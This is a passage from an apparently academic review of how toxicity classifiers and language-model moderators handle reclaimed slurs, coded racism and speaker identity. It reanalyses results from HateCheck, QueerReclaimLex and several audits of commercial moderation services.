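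But we cannot tell from an account's label which of its tweets are hateful. If a white nationalist tweets the time of his next broadcast, that tweet is harmless and should get a low score. If many of his tweets are like this, his average will be low even when the classifier works perfectly. Drag queens can also bully people, and some of their high scores may have been deserved. The researchers read some tweets individually, which answers this objection for those tweets but not for the other 100,000 or so.

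The accounts were still on Twitter when the researchers collected the tweets, which biases the comparison. Moderators and users had already had years to report the worst posts. Extremists with large followings also had good reason to avoid slurs, since losing their accounts meant losing their audience. A drag queen who called a friend the b-word probably felt no such pressure. The white nationalists in the sample may therefore have been more polite than those already banned, whom Perspective might have scored much higher.

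To measure the error properly, researchers would have to draw a random sample of tweets from each group, have people who know the community label them, and compare the false positive rates. They would also need a comparison group that swears a lot but isn't specifically LGBTQ, such as stand-up comedians. If the classifier wrongly flagged drag queens' tweets more often than those of equally foul-mouthed comedians, that would indicate that it has trouble with the words or customs of LGBTQ people, whereas similar rates would indicate that the trouble lies with swearing.

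*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) provides some of the missing human judgments, though for comments from the wider internet. It examined comments on which Perspective and human raters strongly disagreed. Of the comments that Perspective scored high but raters saw as doing little harm, 82% contained profanity, such as "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Of the comments that Perspective scored low but raters found toxic, 39% were attacks on identity, the largest category, and 9% were threats. One threat contained no swear words but described how to gas people with a car's exhaust.

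InternetLab described the same pair of errors, and here human ratings confirm them. The percentages describe only the disagreements, so they do not mean that Perspective was wrong about 82% of profane comments. They also suggest that much of what happened to the drag queens could happen to anyone who swears cheerfully. A group whose members often greet each other with swear words would suffer more from this fault, even if the classifier had learned nothing about drag.

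### Rudeness and hatred

Jigsaw defined toxicity as rudeness or disrespect that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. A defender of Perspective could therefore say that the audit faulted the tool for failing to detect hatred when it was meant to measure rudeness. The performer's rude tweet scored high, and the calmly worded claim about brain volume scored low.

That defence is only partly right, because Jigsaw's public definition covers more than swearing. Telling Black readers that their race has a lower average IQ is disrespectful, and many of them would leave a discussion where people said so. A drag queen's fans, by contrast, follow her for the jokes. The racist tweet therefore arguably deserved the higher score under Jigsaw's definition. The human raters' reaction to identity attacks supports this, since they were also judging toxicity.

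Dias Oliva and colleagues also have an answer that does not depend on the definition. They were studying technologies that companies develop for content moderation. If a site deletes tweets above a certain score, the author loses the tweet whether the score measures rudeness or hatred. Their criticism is therefore strongest against a platform that uses the score to enforce a hate speech policy, and weaker against a newspaper that only wants a civil comment section, since the newspaper can ban swearing by everyone, including drag queens, without misunderstanding anyone.

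Extremists can express hatred without being rude by using dogwhistles, coded terms that mean something hateful to insiders but look innocent to everyone else. "Globalists", for example, can stand for Jews. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) tested how Perspective scores such terms. The researchers took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech classifiers, and filled the blank in each with a dogwhistle, a slur or the standard name of a group, producing 7,665 sentences. Only the inserted term varied within each template, so any difference in score had to come from that term.

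Sentences with dogwhistles scored lower than the others for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack, the attribute whose name is closest to hate speech. So InternetLab probably would not have solved the problem of coded racism by using identity attack instead of toxicity. The test may understate how hard coded racism is to detect, because the rest of each sentence was openly hateful, whereas a practised extremist would also use polite words around the coded term.

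Slurs scored lower on average than the standard names of the groups they target, especially slurs against Jews. This pattern fits the odd results for "queer" and the slur for lesbians. The n-word was an exception, and sentences containing it nearly always scored higher than the same sentences with "Black". So errors in reclaimed speech probably vary by slur, and results for drag queens, who mostly use words about sexuality and gender, may not apply to Black speakers.

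*Critical Perspectives* (2023) presents a benchmark called SASS, which includes a different kind of polite prejudice, such as "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" and "It's weird how she's taller than her husband". Neither sentence contains a slur or a coded term. The benchmark is adversarial, meaning that its designers looked for sentences that Perspective would misjudge, so it shows what kinds of error exist but not how common they are on a website. InternetLab's examples have the same limitation, but the dogwhistle test partly avoids it by comparing versions of one sentence.

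### A score from 2019

InternetLab's scores all come from the version of Perspective running in 2019, which Jigsaw has since replaced. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* reported in 2020 that Perspective had improved "in leaps and bounds" since 2017, though its own audit still found results that worried its authors. The score of 0.76 for "gay" and the order of the accounts may therefore no longer hold.

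The dogwhistle test and the comparison with human raters are related evidence, but neither repeats the audit. An exact repetition would be difficult because Duke's ban removed his account from Twitter, so a new team would need the original collection of tweets. It would also need access to Perspective, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests in February 2026. Researchers who already have access can run the old tweets through the current model until the service closes at the end of December. After that, no one will be able to find out whether the later versions corrected the error.

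### Toxicity as a stand-in for hate

The age of the scores matters less to the question of whether researchers can use a toxicity score to measure hate when nobody has checked it on the people under study. Many researchers have used toxicity scores as measurements. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used Perspective. Of these, 83 evaluated it or compared it with other systems. The other 140 used it as a tool: 50 to measure online discourse, 61 to assess the output of language models, and 29 to filter training data.

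*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), which studies how removing toxic tweets distorts online discussion, calls Perspective "widely acknowledged for its efficacy in identifying hate speech" and supports this with examples of high-scoring tweets that are indeed toxic. InternetLab's examples show why this check is too weak. A list of high-scoring tweets leaves out hateful tweets that scored low, and a list of only the highest-scoring tweets may also leave out friendly insults that scored just above a threshold.

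*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* also compares Perspective with two other classifiers. Perspective's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with those of Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly.) This is useful evidence that the results do not depend on one company's software. But if all three overrate swear words and underrate polite racism, they will make the same mistakes about drag queens. Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it could easily have the same biases as Perspective.

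The error is particularly damaging when researchers compare groups. Let $H$ be the true average level of hate in a group's posts, and $B$ the average amount by which the classifier overstates it. The difference that a researcher measures between groups 1 and 2 is then

$$(H_1 - H_2) + (B_1 - B_2).$$

In an invented example, the true level of hatefulness on a common scale is 0.02 for drag queens and 0.20 for white nationalists. The classifier overstates the first by 0.26 and the second by 0.05, which gives measured levels of 0.28 and 0.25. The drag queens appear slightly more hateful, although the white nationalists are much more hateful. Collecting ten times as many tweets would make both measured levels more precise but would not reduce either overstatement.

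The two errors would cancel out if they were equal. It is fairly reasonable to assume they are when a researcher compares the same forum before and after a rule change, provided its members keep talking the same way. The tweets InternetLab analyzed give good reason to doubt that assumption when one group greets its friends with the b-word and the other has learned to express its racism politely.

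## Controlled tests with reclaimed slurs and stated speakers

The drag queens and white nationalists in InternetLab's audit differed in topic and vocabulary as well as identity, so the gap between their scores could have had many causes. A controlled test, such as the dogwhistle test, rules out most of these causes by changing one thing about a sentence and keeping everything else the same.

A researcher can test a moderation system with the sentence "I wish I had another queer coworker" by replacing "queer" with the f-slur, or by keeping the wording and adding a note that a gay person wrote it. The first change measures how much the system relies on the word, and the second measures whether it can use information about the speaker. On friendly sentences like this one, a good system should react little to the slur and a lot to the stated author.

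### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is an early test of this kind. It borrows functional testing from software engineering, where a tester checks one behaviour at a time using inputs with known correct outputs. It has 3,728 short English texts divided into 29 tests, one of which covers reclaimed slurs. The researchers chose the tests partly by interviewing 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee described how LGBT people called themselves "queer", other users reported them, and the posts were then hidden.

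The reclaimed-slur test contains 81 texts. In one, the speaker boasts of being the freshest n-word in the room, using the spelling without the final r. The researchers wrote the texts themselves, then showed them to acquaintances from the relevant groups, who judged every use valid and realistic. Five trained annotators also labelled each text, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed with the intended label.

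They tested four systems in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, one trained on labelled tweets from Davidson and colleagues and the other on labelled tweets from Founta and colleagues. The other two were Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5 on its identity attack score, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table shows how many reclaimed uses each system correctly left unflagged.

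| Reclaimed slur | Texts | BERT (Davidson tweets) | BERT (Founta tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F-slur, long and short forms | 32 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| B-word | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| All | 81 | 32 (39.5%) | 27 (33.3%) | 23 (28.4%) | 15 (18.5%) |

Random guessing would have classified about half of the reclaimed slurs correctly. All four systems correctly passed at least 98% of HateCheck's harmless profanity, such as "I wish someone could get me the f*** out of here", so swearing in general didn't cause the errors.

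Perspective flagged 66% of the texts that used slurs hatefully and 72% of the texts that reclaimed them. The other three systems also flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. This comparison isn't fully controlled, since the hateful texts included slurs against Muslims, immigrants and disabled people that may have been less common in the systems' training data. But it shows no sign that any of the four systems distinguished the two uses.

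Jeshion's account of reclamation predicts fewer errors on "queer" than on the n-word if a classifier has been trained equally on both. Perspective and one version of BERT fit this prediction, but the other version of BERT got 17 of the 19 n-word texts right and none of the "queer" ones. The two versions have the same architecture, so the difference must come mainly from their training tweets, and these results are therefore not a fair test of her account.

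These results are now out of date, because Jigsaw has replaced the version of Perspective tested here and language models have largely taken over from classifiers like BERT. The test also exists only in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages had no direct equivalents.

### QueerReclaimLex

HateCheck's test cases include no information about the speaker. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, varied both the slur and the stated speaker. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. From these they picked tweets that seemed to use a slur without contempt but that Detoxify, the free toxicity classifier, rated as highly toxic. They then replaced the slur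 in each tweet with a blank to make 109 templates.

They then filled each blank with eight different words in turn. Five of these, including the t-slur, "sissy" and "femboy", refer to people who depart from gender norms. The other three were "queer", the f-slur and a slur for lesbians. Eight words in 109 templates make 872 possible texts. The researchers called the collection QueerReclaimLex.

Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the texts, two for each combination of template and slur. They scored every text twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author did not. A score of 1 meant harmful, 0 meant harmless, and 0.5 meant uncertain. The researchers removed 88 texts that one annotator scored 0 and the other scored 1.

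The annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful when the author was in-group and 82.4% when the author was out-group. Their judgments also depended on how the slur was used. They objected to in-group authors most often for applying the slur to somebody else, and were more lenient towards out-group authors who were quoting, criticizing someone else's slur, or discussing the word itself.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of harm the annotators used. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, apply only to out-group authors. An in-group author can do harm only by causing reasonable fear of injury or by defending an oppressive system. Under this definition, a gay man who humiliates another gay man with the f-slur has arguably done no harm unless he also makes him fear injury.

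### From a tweet to a score

One of the original tweets reads "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker". The researchers replaced "queer" with a blank, then filled the blank with the t-slur. Two annotators considered how harmful the new sentence would be if its author were trans, and then if its author were not.

The researchers also gave texts like this one to three language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They used three kinds of prompt. The basic prompt contained the definition of harm, the post and a request for a score between 0 and 1. Another added a sentence stating the author's identity, such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The longest also included four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. In one of these, a customer doesn't want to pay for her coffee because a "transvestite" is serving her. In their sample answer, the researchers explain that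 a trans author is describing an occasion when somebody used a slur against them, and they give the post a score of 0.

All three models gave their highest average scores to the f-slur, the t-slur and one other slur for trans women. Replacing "queer" with the t-slur therefore probably raised the score of the tweet about the coworker, even though the writer still wanted company.

Dorn and colleagues measured this effect by calculating how much of the variation in scores the choice of slur explained. With the basic prompt, it explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with 5% or less in the annotators' scores. This gap is the study's clearest evidence that the models relied too heavily on the slur. The models' percentages fell as the prompts added context.

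### Stating the author's identity

The table gives each language model's F1 score for identifying harmful texts. The "in" columns compare the model's answers with the annotators' judgments for in-group authors, and the "out" columns use their judgments for out-group authors.

| Model | Basic, in | Author stated, in | Worked examples, in | Basic, out | Author stated, out | Worked examples, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
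| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The out-group scores are much higher partly because most of the texts were judged harmful when the author was assumed to be an out-group member. A program that flagged everything would score about 0.27 on the in-group judgments and 0.90 on the out-group ones, and none of the models reached 0.90. The basic prompt also gave the models no information about the author, so they could not have matched two opposite sets of judgments.

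A more direct measure is how often a model's verdict changed with the stated author. If $h$ is the share of texts that are harmful, $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the share of texts a model flagged is $Rh/P$. When the prompt stated that an in-group member had written the post, Llama 2 had a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.92, so it flagged roughly

$$\frac{0.92 \times 0.155}{0.18} \approx 79\%$$

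of the texts. For out-group authors the same calculation gives about 83%. A plain statement of who was speaking therefore made almost no difference to Llama 2.

When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 2 flagged about 30% of texts by in-group authors and 82% of those by out-group authors, fairly close to the annotators' 15.5% and 82.4%. GPT-3.5 flagged about 45% and 50%, lower rates for both groups than without the examples. Mistral flagged about 14% and 50%, but it flagged only 28% of the harmful texts by in-group authors.

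The worked examples evidently led Llama 2 to use a fact that had not affected its earlier answers. We can't tell whether the reasoning in them mattered, because the researchers didn't test examples without reasoning. The paper's discussion also reports that F1 fell by an average of 19.8% when the prompt identified the author as in-group. In the results table, however, the in-group scores rose for GPT-3.5 and barely changed for the other two models.

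The study also tested Perspective and Detoxify, which take no information about the author. Both wrongly flagged many texts that were harmless when written by an in-group author, and missed more than half of those that were harmful when written by an out-group author. Detoxify's poor result was to be expected, since the researchers had chosen the original tweets because Detoxify rated them toxic.

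### The F1 of 0.24

In the study's best-known result, no model had an F1 above 0.24 on the 464 texts whose wording made both annotators think the author belonged to the group. In one of these texts, the writer says that not all members of the group can code and "some of us are actually really dumb". For in-group authors as a whole, the best F1 was Llama 2's 0.53.

Cohen (2024), in *Flagged for Being Queer*, an article from the researchers' university, interpreted the figure as models being "right less than 24% of the time", but F1 does not measure the share of correct answers. Every recall figure for these texts is a multiple of one fifteenth, which, together with the precision figures, implies that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. With so few harmful texts, even a small proportion of mistakes on the harmless ones sharply lowers precision, and therefore F1.

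The 0.24 score came from Mistral with worked examples. Its precision of 0.19 and recall of 0.33 mean that it flagged about 26 texts, of which five were harmful and 21 were not. It therefore wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless texts and classified about 93% of all texts correctly. Its more serious failure was missing ten of the 15 harmful texts.

Other results were much worse for in-group speakers. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless texts in this set, and Llama 2 nearly half. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced Llama 2's rate to about 15%.

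Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models did worst on the texts with the clearest signs of in-group authorship. The F1 scores can't establish this, because harmful content was also much rarer among those texts. The F1 score of a program that flagged every text would also have fallen, from 0.27 to 0.06. The lower scores are therefore not good evidence against Bianchi's view that signs of membership make a reclaimed use easier to recognise.

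### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the QueerReclaimLex experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but researchers still use HateCheck. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) used it to test three language models with several definitions of hate speech, and results on reclaimed slurs still varied widely by model. On average, Llama 3 misjudged 71% of them, about the same as Perspective in 2020, and Flan-T5 misjudged 48%. Mistral did better: reclaimed slurs were not among its 14 worst categories, all of which had error rates above 22%.

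In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) report running HateCheck in September 2026 on four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful texts and the share of non-hateful texts that a model classifies correctly. Reclaimed slurs have little effect on it because they make up only 81 of HateCheck's 1,165 non-hateful texts. A model that misjudged all 81 and made no other mistakes would score 0.965, the same as GLM-5.3-Flash.

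GLM's errors were less extreme, but they clustered on reclaimed slurs. Of the 13 harmless texts about Black people that it wrongly flagged, eight were reclaimed uses. HateCheck has 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, so GLM apparently misjudged about two in five. That is clearly better than Perspective, which misjudged all 19, but it is still a high error rate for texts chosen for being unambiguous. GLM's false positives on texts about gay people were also concentrated in reclaimed slurs and in harmless words that look like slurs.

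Wang and Song also compared sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. Across all harmless texts, GLM had wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On the matched sentences, its error rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points higher than its average for the other groups (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the original gap therefore came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. GLM seems much less likely than early versions of Perspective to wrongly flag text because it contains the word "Black", but it still wrongly flags reclaimed uses of the n-word.

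HateCheck's texts have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training, and their scores could overstate how well they handle new sentences. Chance and Chang found that eight newer systems agreed with community annotators at rates close to chance on posts that people actually wrote.

### Limits of a fixed sentence

Swapping one slur for another can change the meaning of the rest of the sentence, which the test is supposed to hold fixed. One QueerReclaimLex template is a joke about who names exercises such as curtsy lunges and "[SLUR] squats". The original was presumably about the sissy squat, a real exercise. The joke no longer works with "queer" or the f-slur in the blank, so a change in score could come from losing the joke rather than from the new word.

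A swap can also change who counts as in-group. The tweet about a queer coworker came from someone with non-binary pronouns, but once it contains the t-slur, the test requires a trans author. The annotators then had to imagine an author who might never have written the sentence. Of the six annotators, four described their own identities. All four identified with "queer" but only one with the t-slur, so some judgments about in-group speech probably came from people who would not use the word for themselves.

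QueerReclaimLex also had only two annotators for each text. They agreed on 83% of the texts for in-group authors and 69.5% for out-group authors. Chance and colleagues asked members of targeted groups whether they would want a moderation model to report a post containing the f-slur, n-word or b-word as hate speech if the author were in-group, and if the author were out-group. Their annotators agreed far less. The different wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. The QueerReclaimLex annotators also worked from a detailed definition of harm, which may have increased agreement because it left them fewer questions to answer differently.

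Both tests also leave out the thread, the audience and the tone of voice. A system that fails on a single sentence might do better with the whole conversation, and one that passes might still fail on a post whose meaning depends on an earlier message.

Prompts that state the author's identity give a model more information than a platform usually has. A real moderator might see only a pride flag in the author's profile and a few old posts, and a harasser can display a flag too. Llama 2's improvement shows that a model can use a reliable statement about the speaker. It would presumably gain less from uncertain clues, and it might wrongly excuse abuse from someone who falsely claimed to belong to the group.

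## Audits of commercial moderation services and language-model moderators

HateCheck and QueerReclaimLex test systems on sentences that researchers prepared for the purpose. In an audit, researchers send a service thousands of texts that people have already labelled and count its errors, usually without access to the model. Most audits examine speech about minorities in general, so reclaimed slurs are only one source of error among many. Chance and Chang concentrated on reclaimed slurs but had only 300 posts.

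### Five services and five million queries

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited Perspective and the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries, using four collections of English texts. One collection, HateXplain, contains short human-written posts, many openly abusive. Another, ToxiGen, is partly machine-written and contains text that insults groups without using slurs, such as a claim that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin.

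The table shows how many permissible texts each service flagged and how many hateful ones it missed.

| Service | HateXplain, wrongly flagged | HateXplain, missed | ToxiGen, wrongly flagged | ToxiGen, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
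| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Every service flagged at least two-fifths of the permissible posts in HateXplain. On ToxiGen, the same services flagged fewer permissible texts but missed much more of the hate. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so OpenAI's error rates on permissible and hateful texts imply an accuracy of about 81%, but its reported accuracy is 70.3%. At that accuracy, it would have missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

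Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a system ranks texts, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen permissible one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, even though it scored most of the hateful ones below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged even more of the permissible posts in HateXplain, where Perspective's AUC was only 0.70.

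### Identity words

Hartmann and colleagues tested how words for minorities affected the services' scores by replacing them with the matching words for majorities and keeping the rest of each sentence the same. Most of the minority words raised the score, and words for LGBTQ people did so in every service. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority word. OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five.

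They also analysed the services' mistakes with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a score by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the score changes. In OpenAI's false positives on HateXplain, the five largest contributors included "jews" and both spellings of the n-word. The spelling without the final r is some evidence of an in-group speaker, but here it raised the score. These lists need some caution because they cover only mistakes, so a word that raises scores will appear in them even if it also helps the service catch real abuse.

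The same dependence on identity words helps explain the missed hate. The researchers read a sample of 1,086 missed texts and classed 19% to 28% of each service's misses as implicit hate, which has no slurs or openly hateful wording. Other misses referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name. Positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" also helped hateful sentences pass. InternetLab had found similar errors of both kinds in a few tweets by drag queens and white nationalists, and this audit found them across five services and thousands of texts.

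The bias against identity words is a particular problem for reclaimed slurs. On Bianchi's account, the best evidence that a slur is reclaimed is that the speaker belongs to the group it targets. A writer who shows this by adding "I'm gay" also adds a word that these services associate with abuse. The audit did not test such additions to posts containing slurs, so we don't know how large the effect would be.

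### Reclaimed slurs among the false positives

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and sorted them by apparent cause. The table shows the share of each service's false positives attributed to some of these causes.

| Apparent cause | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
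| Other use of a slur | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| Neutral text with an identity word | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |

Counter-speech, which answers or challenges hate, often repeats the hateful words. It made up between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives.

The top row gives reclaimed slurs as a share of each service's mistakes, not how often each service misjudged a reclaimed slur. It therefore doesn't show that Google and Perspective handle reclaimed slurs perfectly or that OpenAI handles them worst. In an invented example, two services each receive 100 permissible posts containing reclaimed slurs. Service A wrongly flags 90 of them, along with 1,410 other permissible posts, so reclaimed slurs are 6% of its false positives. Service B wrongly flags only 10 of them, along with 90 other permissible posts, so its share is higher,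 at 10%, even though it made one-ninth as many mistakes on reclaimed slurs.

We can't calculate an error rate because the audit doesn't report how many reclaimed slurs were in the collections, including those the services correctly left alone. Google wrongly flagged more than three-quarters of the permissible HateXplain posts, so it probably flagged reclaimed slurs too. Perspective's 0% is also hard to reconcile with HateCheck, where an earlier version of Perspective misclassified 58 of 81 reclaimed uses. The coders may have put some reclaimed slurs in the row for other uses, since a short post often doesn't show who is speaking.

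This audit is therefore good evidence that four of the five services have trouble with identity words and that all five miss implicit hate. It also confirms that some of them flag reclaimed slurs and that all of them flag counter-speech, but its results can't be used to rank the services on either of these two errors.

### Nine groups and a ratio

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, asked whether services wrongly flag speech about some groups more often than other speech. They define speech suppression for a group $i$ as

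$$\frac{\text{false positive rate for permissible texts about group } i}{\text{false positive rate for all permissible texts}}.$$

If a service flags 10% of all permissible texts but 20% of those about Muslims, the ratio for Muslims is 2. For services that return scores, the ratio compares the median scores of permissible texts instead.

The researchers used seven collections with about 568,000 texts. Four contain comments, tweets and forum posts. The other three resemble what people write with chatbots, and two of those consist of plot summaries of films and television episodes. Nobody had labelled the plots for moderation, so the researchers treated a plot as permissible if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13-year-olds. They tagged the texts for nine groups: men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT and disabled people.

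The services were Perspective, the moderation services from Google and OpenAI, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's general language model Claude with a moderation prompt. The table lists the group with the highest ratio for each service.

| Service | Comments, tweets and forum posts | Plots and chatbot texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
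| OpenAI (scores) | Non-Christian, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude (flags) | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

A group with a higher ratio can still have a lower rate of wrongful flags, because each ratio is relative to the overall rate for that kind of text. OpenAI wrongly flagged about 20% of all permissible comments and posts, so the ratio of 2.19 for those about non-Christian religions means it wrongly flagged about 44% of them. It wrongly flagged only about 3% of the plots and chatbot texts, so the higher ratio of 5.05 for those about men means it wrongly flagged about 15% of them.

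The ratio also has a ceiling. If a service wrongly flags 60% of all permissible texts, its ratio for any group cannot exceed 1.67, because it can't flag more than 100% of that group's texts. Proebsting and colleagues report a 60% rate for Claude on comments and posts but a ratio of 1.97 for texts about white people, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. A service that flagged everything would have a ratio of 1 for every group and would therefore look perfectly fair.

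One of the collections uses fixed phrases in which only the identity word changes, so the rest of the text can't explain differences between groups. On these phrases, Perspective's ratio for LGBT words was 3.6 and OpenAI's was 3.59. OpenAI had trained its model on similar phrases, which reduced its wrongful flags to almost nothing for most groups, but not for LGBT or straight people.

These results concern speech about a group, regardless of who wrote it. A statistical model in the study includes a variable for texts tagged because they contained slurs or slang, and Llama Guard and Claude had roughly half the odds of wrongly flagging such texts. This is weak evidence that they handle reclaimed slurs well, because the list of slurs and slang came from Wikipedia and includes "gaymer", "fairy", "queen bee" and the name "Ann". The researchers also used the list to tag only three of the seven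 collections, so the variable may partly reflect which collection a text came from.

The closest thing to evidence on in-group speech is a sample of 50 permissible comments and posts that Perspective had scored high. Many contained crude language that insulted nobody, which fits the earlier finding that Perspective scores friendly swearing too high.

### Eight systems and 300 posts

Chance and Chang tested four systems built for moderation and paired each with a general-purpose language model. The pairs were OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1, Google's ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, and the Allen Institute's WildGuard and a chat model that the paper calls WildChat. They expected the general models to do better because they thought training for moderation makes a model less sensitive to context.

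The 300 posts, 100 each for the f-slur, n-word and b-word, came from the collection that Chance and colleagues had asked members of the targeted groups to label. A post counted as reclaimed if most of its annotators saw pride or insular reclamation in it, and as derogatory otherwise.

Across all three slurs, agreement between the systems and these labels ranged from a kappa of -0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04.

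Models built for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than their general-purpose counterparts. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than its counterpart, and the other two pairs were close. Whether a post containing a reclaimed slur stays up may therefore depend largely on which product the platform bought.

With 100 n-word posts, kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 in either direction, so slightly negative values are compatible with chance. For all 300 posts the margin is about 0.11, so the best systems did clearly better than chance, while the worst can't be distinguished from it.

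Chance and Chang point out that the poor results on the n-word harm Black users, but say they can't establish the cause. The n-word labels may be less reliable, since the annotators also agreed least about the n-word and most about the b-word. The source of the posts may also matter. DynaHate, a collection whose writers were trying to fool a hate speech classifier, supplied 65 of the b-word posts, compared with 44 of the n-word posts and 32 of those with the f-slur. Most of the others came from Twitter. Writers who set out to produce hate speech may make the hostility plainer than Twitter users do, which would make the b-word posts easier to judge.

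Chance and colleagues also chose only posts that Detoxify had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. The audit's error rates therefore don't measure how often these systems would misjudge slurs in an ordinary feed.

### Flags and policies

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its accuracy of 0.37 implies that it also flagged about nine in ten derogatory posts, so its verdicts were useless for telling the two apart. This is a rather unfair measure of WildGuard's quality, though, because its makers designed it to check conversations with chatbots. It reports whether a user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused, but the posts Chance and Chang gave it contained no requests. Every post also contained a slur, so we can't tell whether WildGuard was reacting to the slurs or would have flagged almost any rude post in this format.

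The result is still a useful warning to a platform that wants to use WildGuard on social media posts. Chance and Chang make this argument, noting that companies increasingly use moderation systems in settings they weren't designed for.

Llama Guard 3's written policy prohibits content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race. A friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur does neither, so the model should not flag it under that policy. Llama Guard nevertheless flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-slur at high rates, nearly always as hate, and it assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to much the same categories.

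The comparison treats any flag from Llama Guard or WildGuard as a verdict of "derogatory". This is reasonable for measuring over-moderation, because the writer loses the post whichever category the software chose. It is weaker evidence of whether a system can recognise how a slur is being used, because a system could recognise that a sexual joke uses a slur affectionately and still flag the joke as sexual content. This probably matters little for Llama Guard, since each category other than hate had fewer than ten posts.

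The label "derogatory" is too broad. Annotators could choose pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. That would include a post by someone who recalls being called a slur at school, even though they are neither reclaiming the slur nor insulting anyone. A model that correctly called such a post harmless would be marked wrong.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

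Chance and Chang compared two prompts to test whether explaining reclamation would reduce misreadings. The basic prompt named the slur and asked whether the post used it in a reclaimed or derogatory way. The fuller one defined both terms and described eight contexts in which people use slurs, such as quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech.

F1 for reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Among the verdicts that changed, Gemma 2 corrected more errors than it introduced for all three slurs, whereas most changes in Llama 3.1 and WildChat were for the worse. The same definitions can therefore help one model and harm another, so an operator would have to test them on the model it uses.

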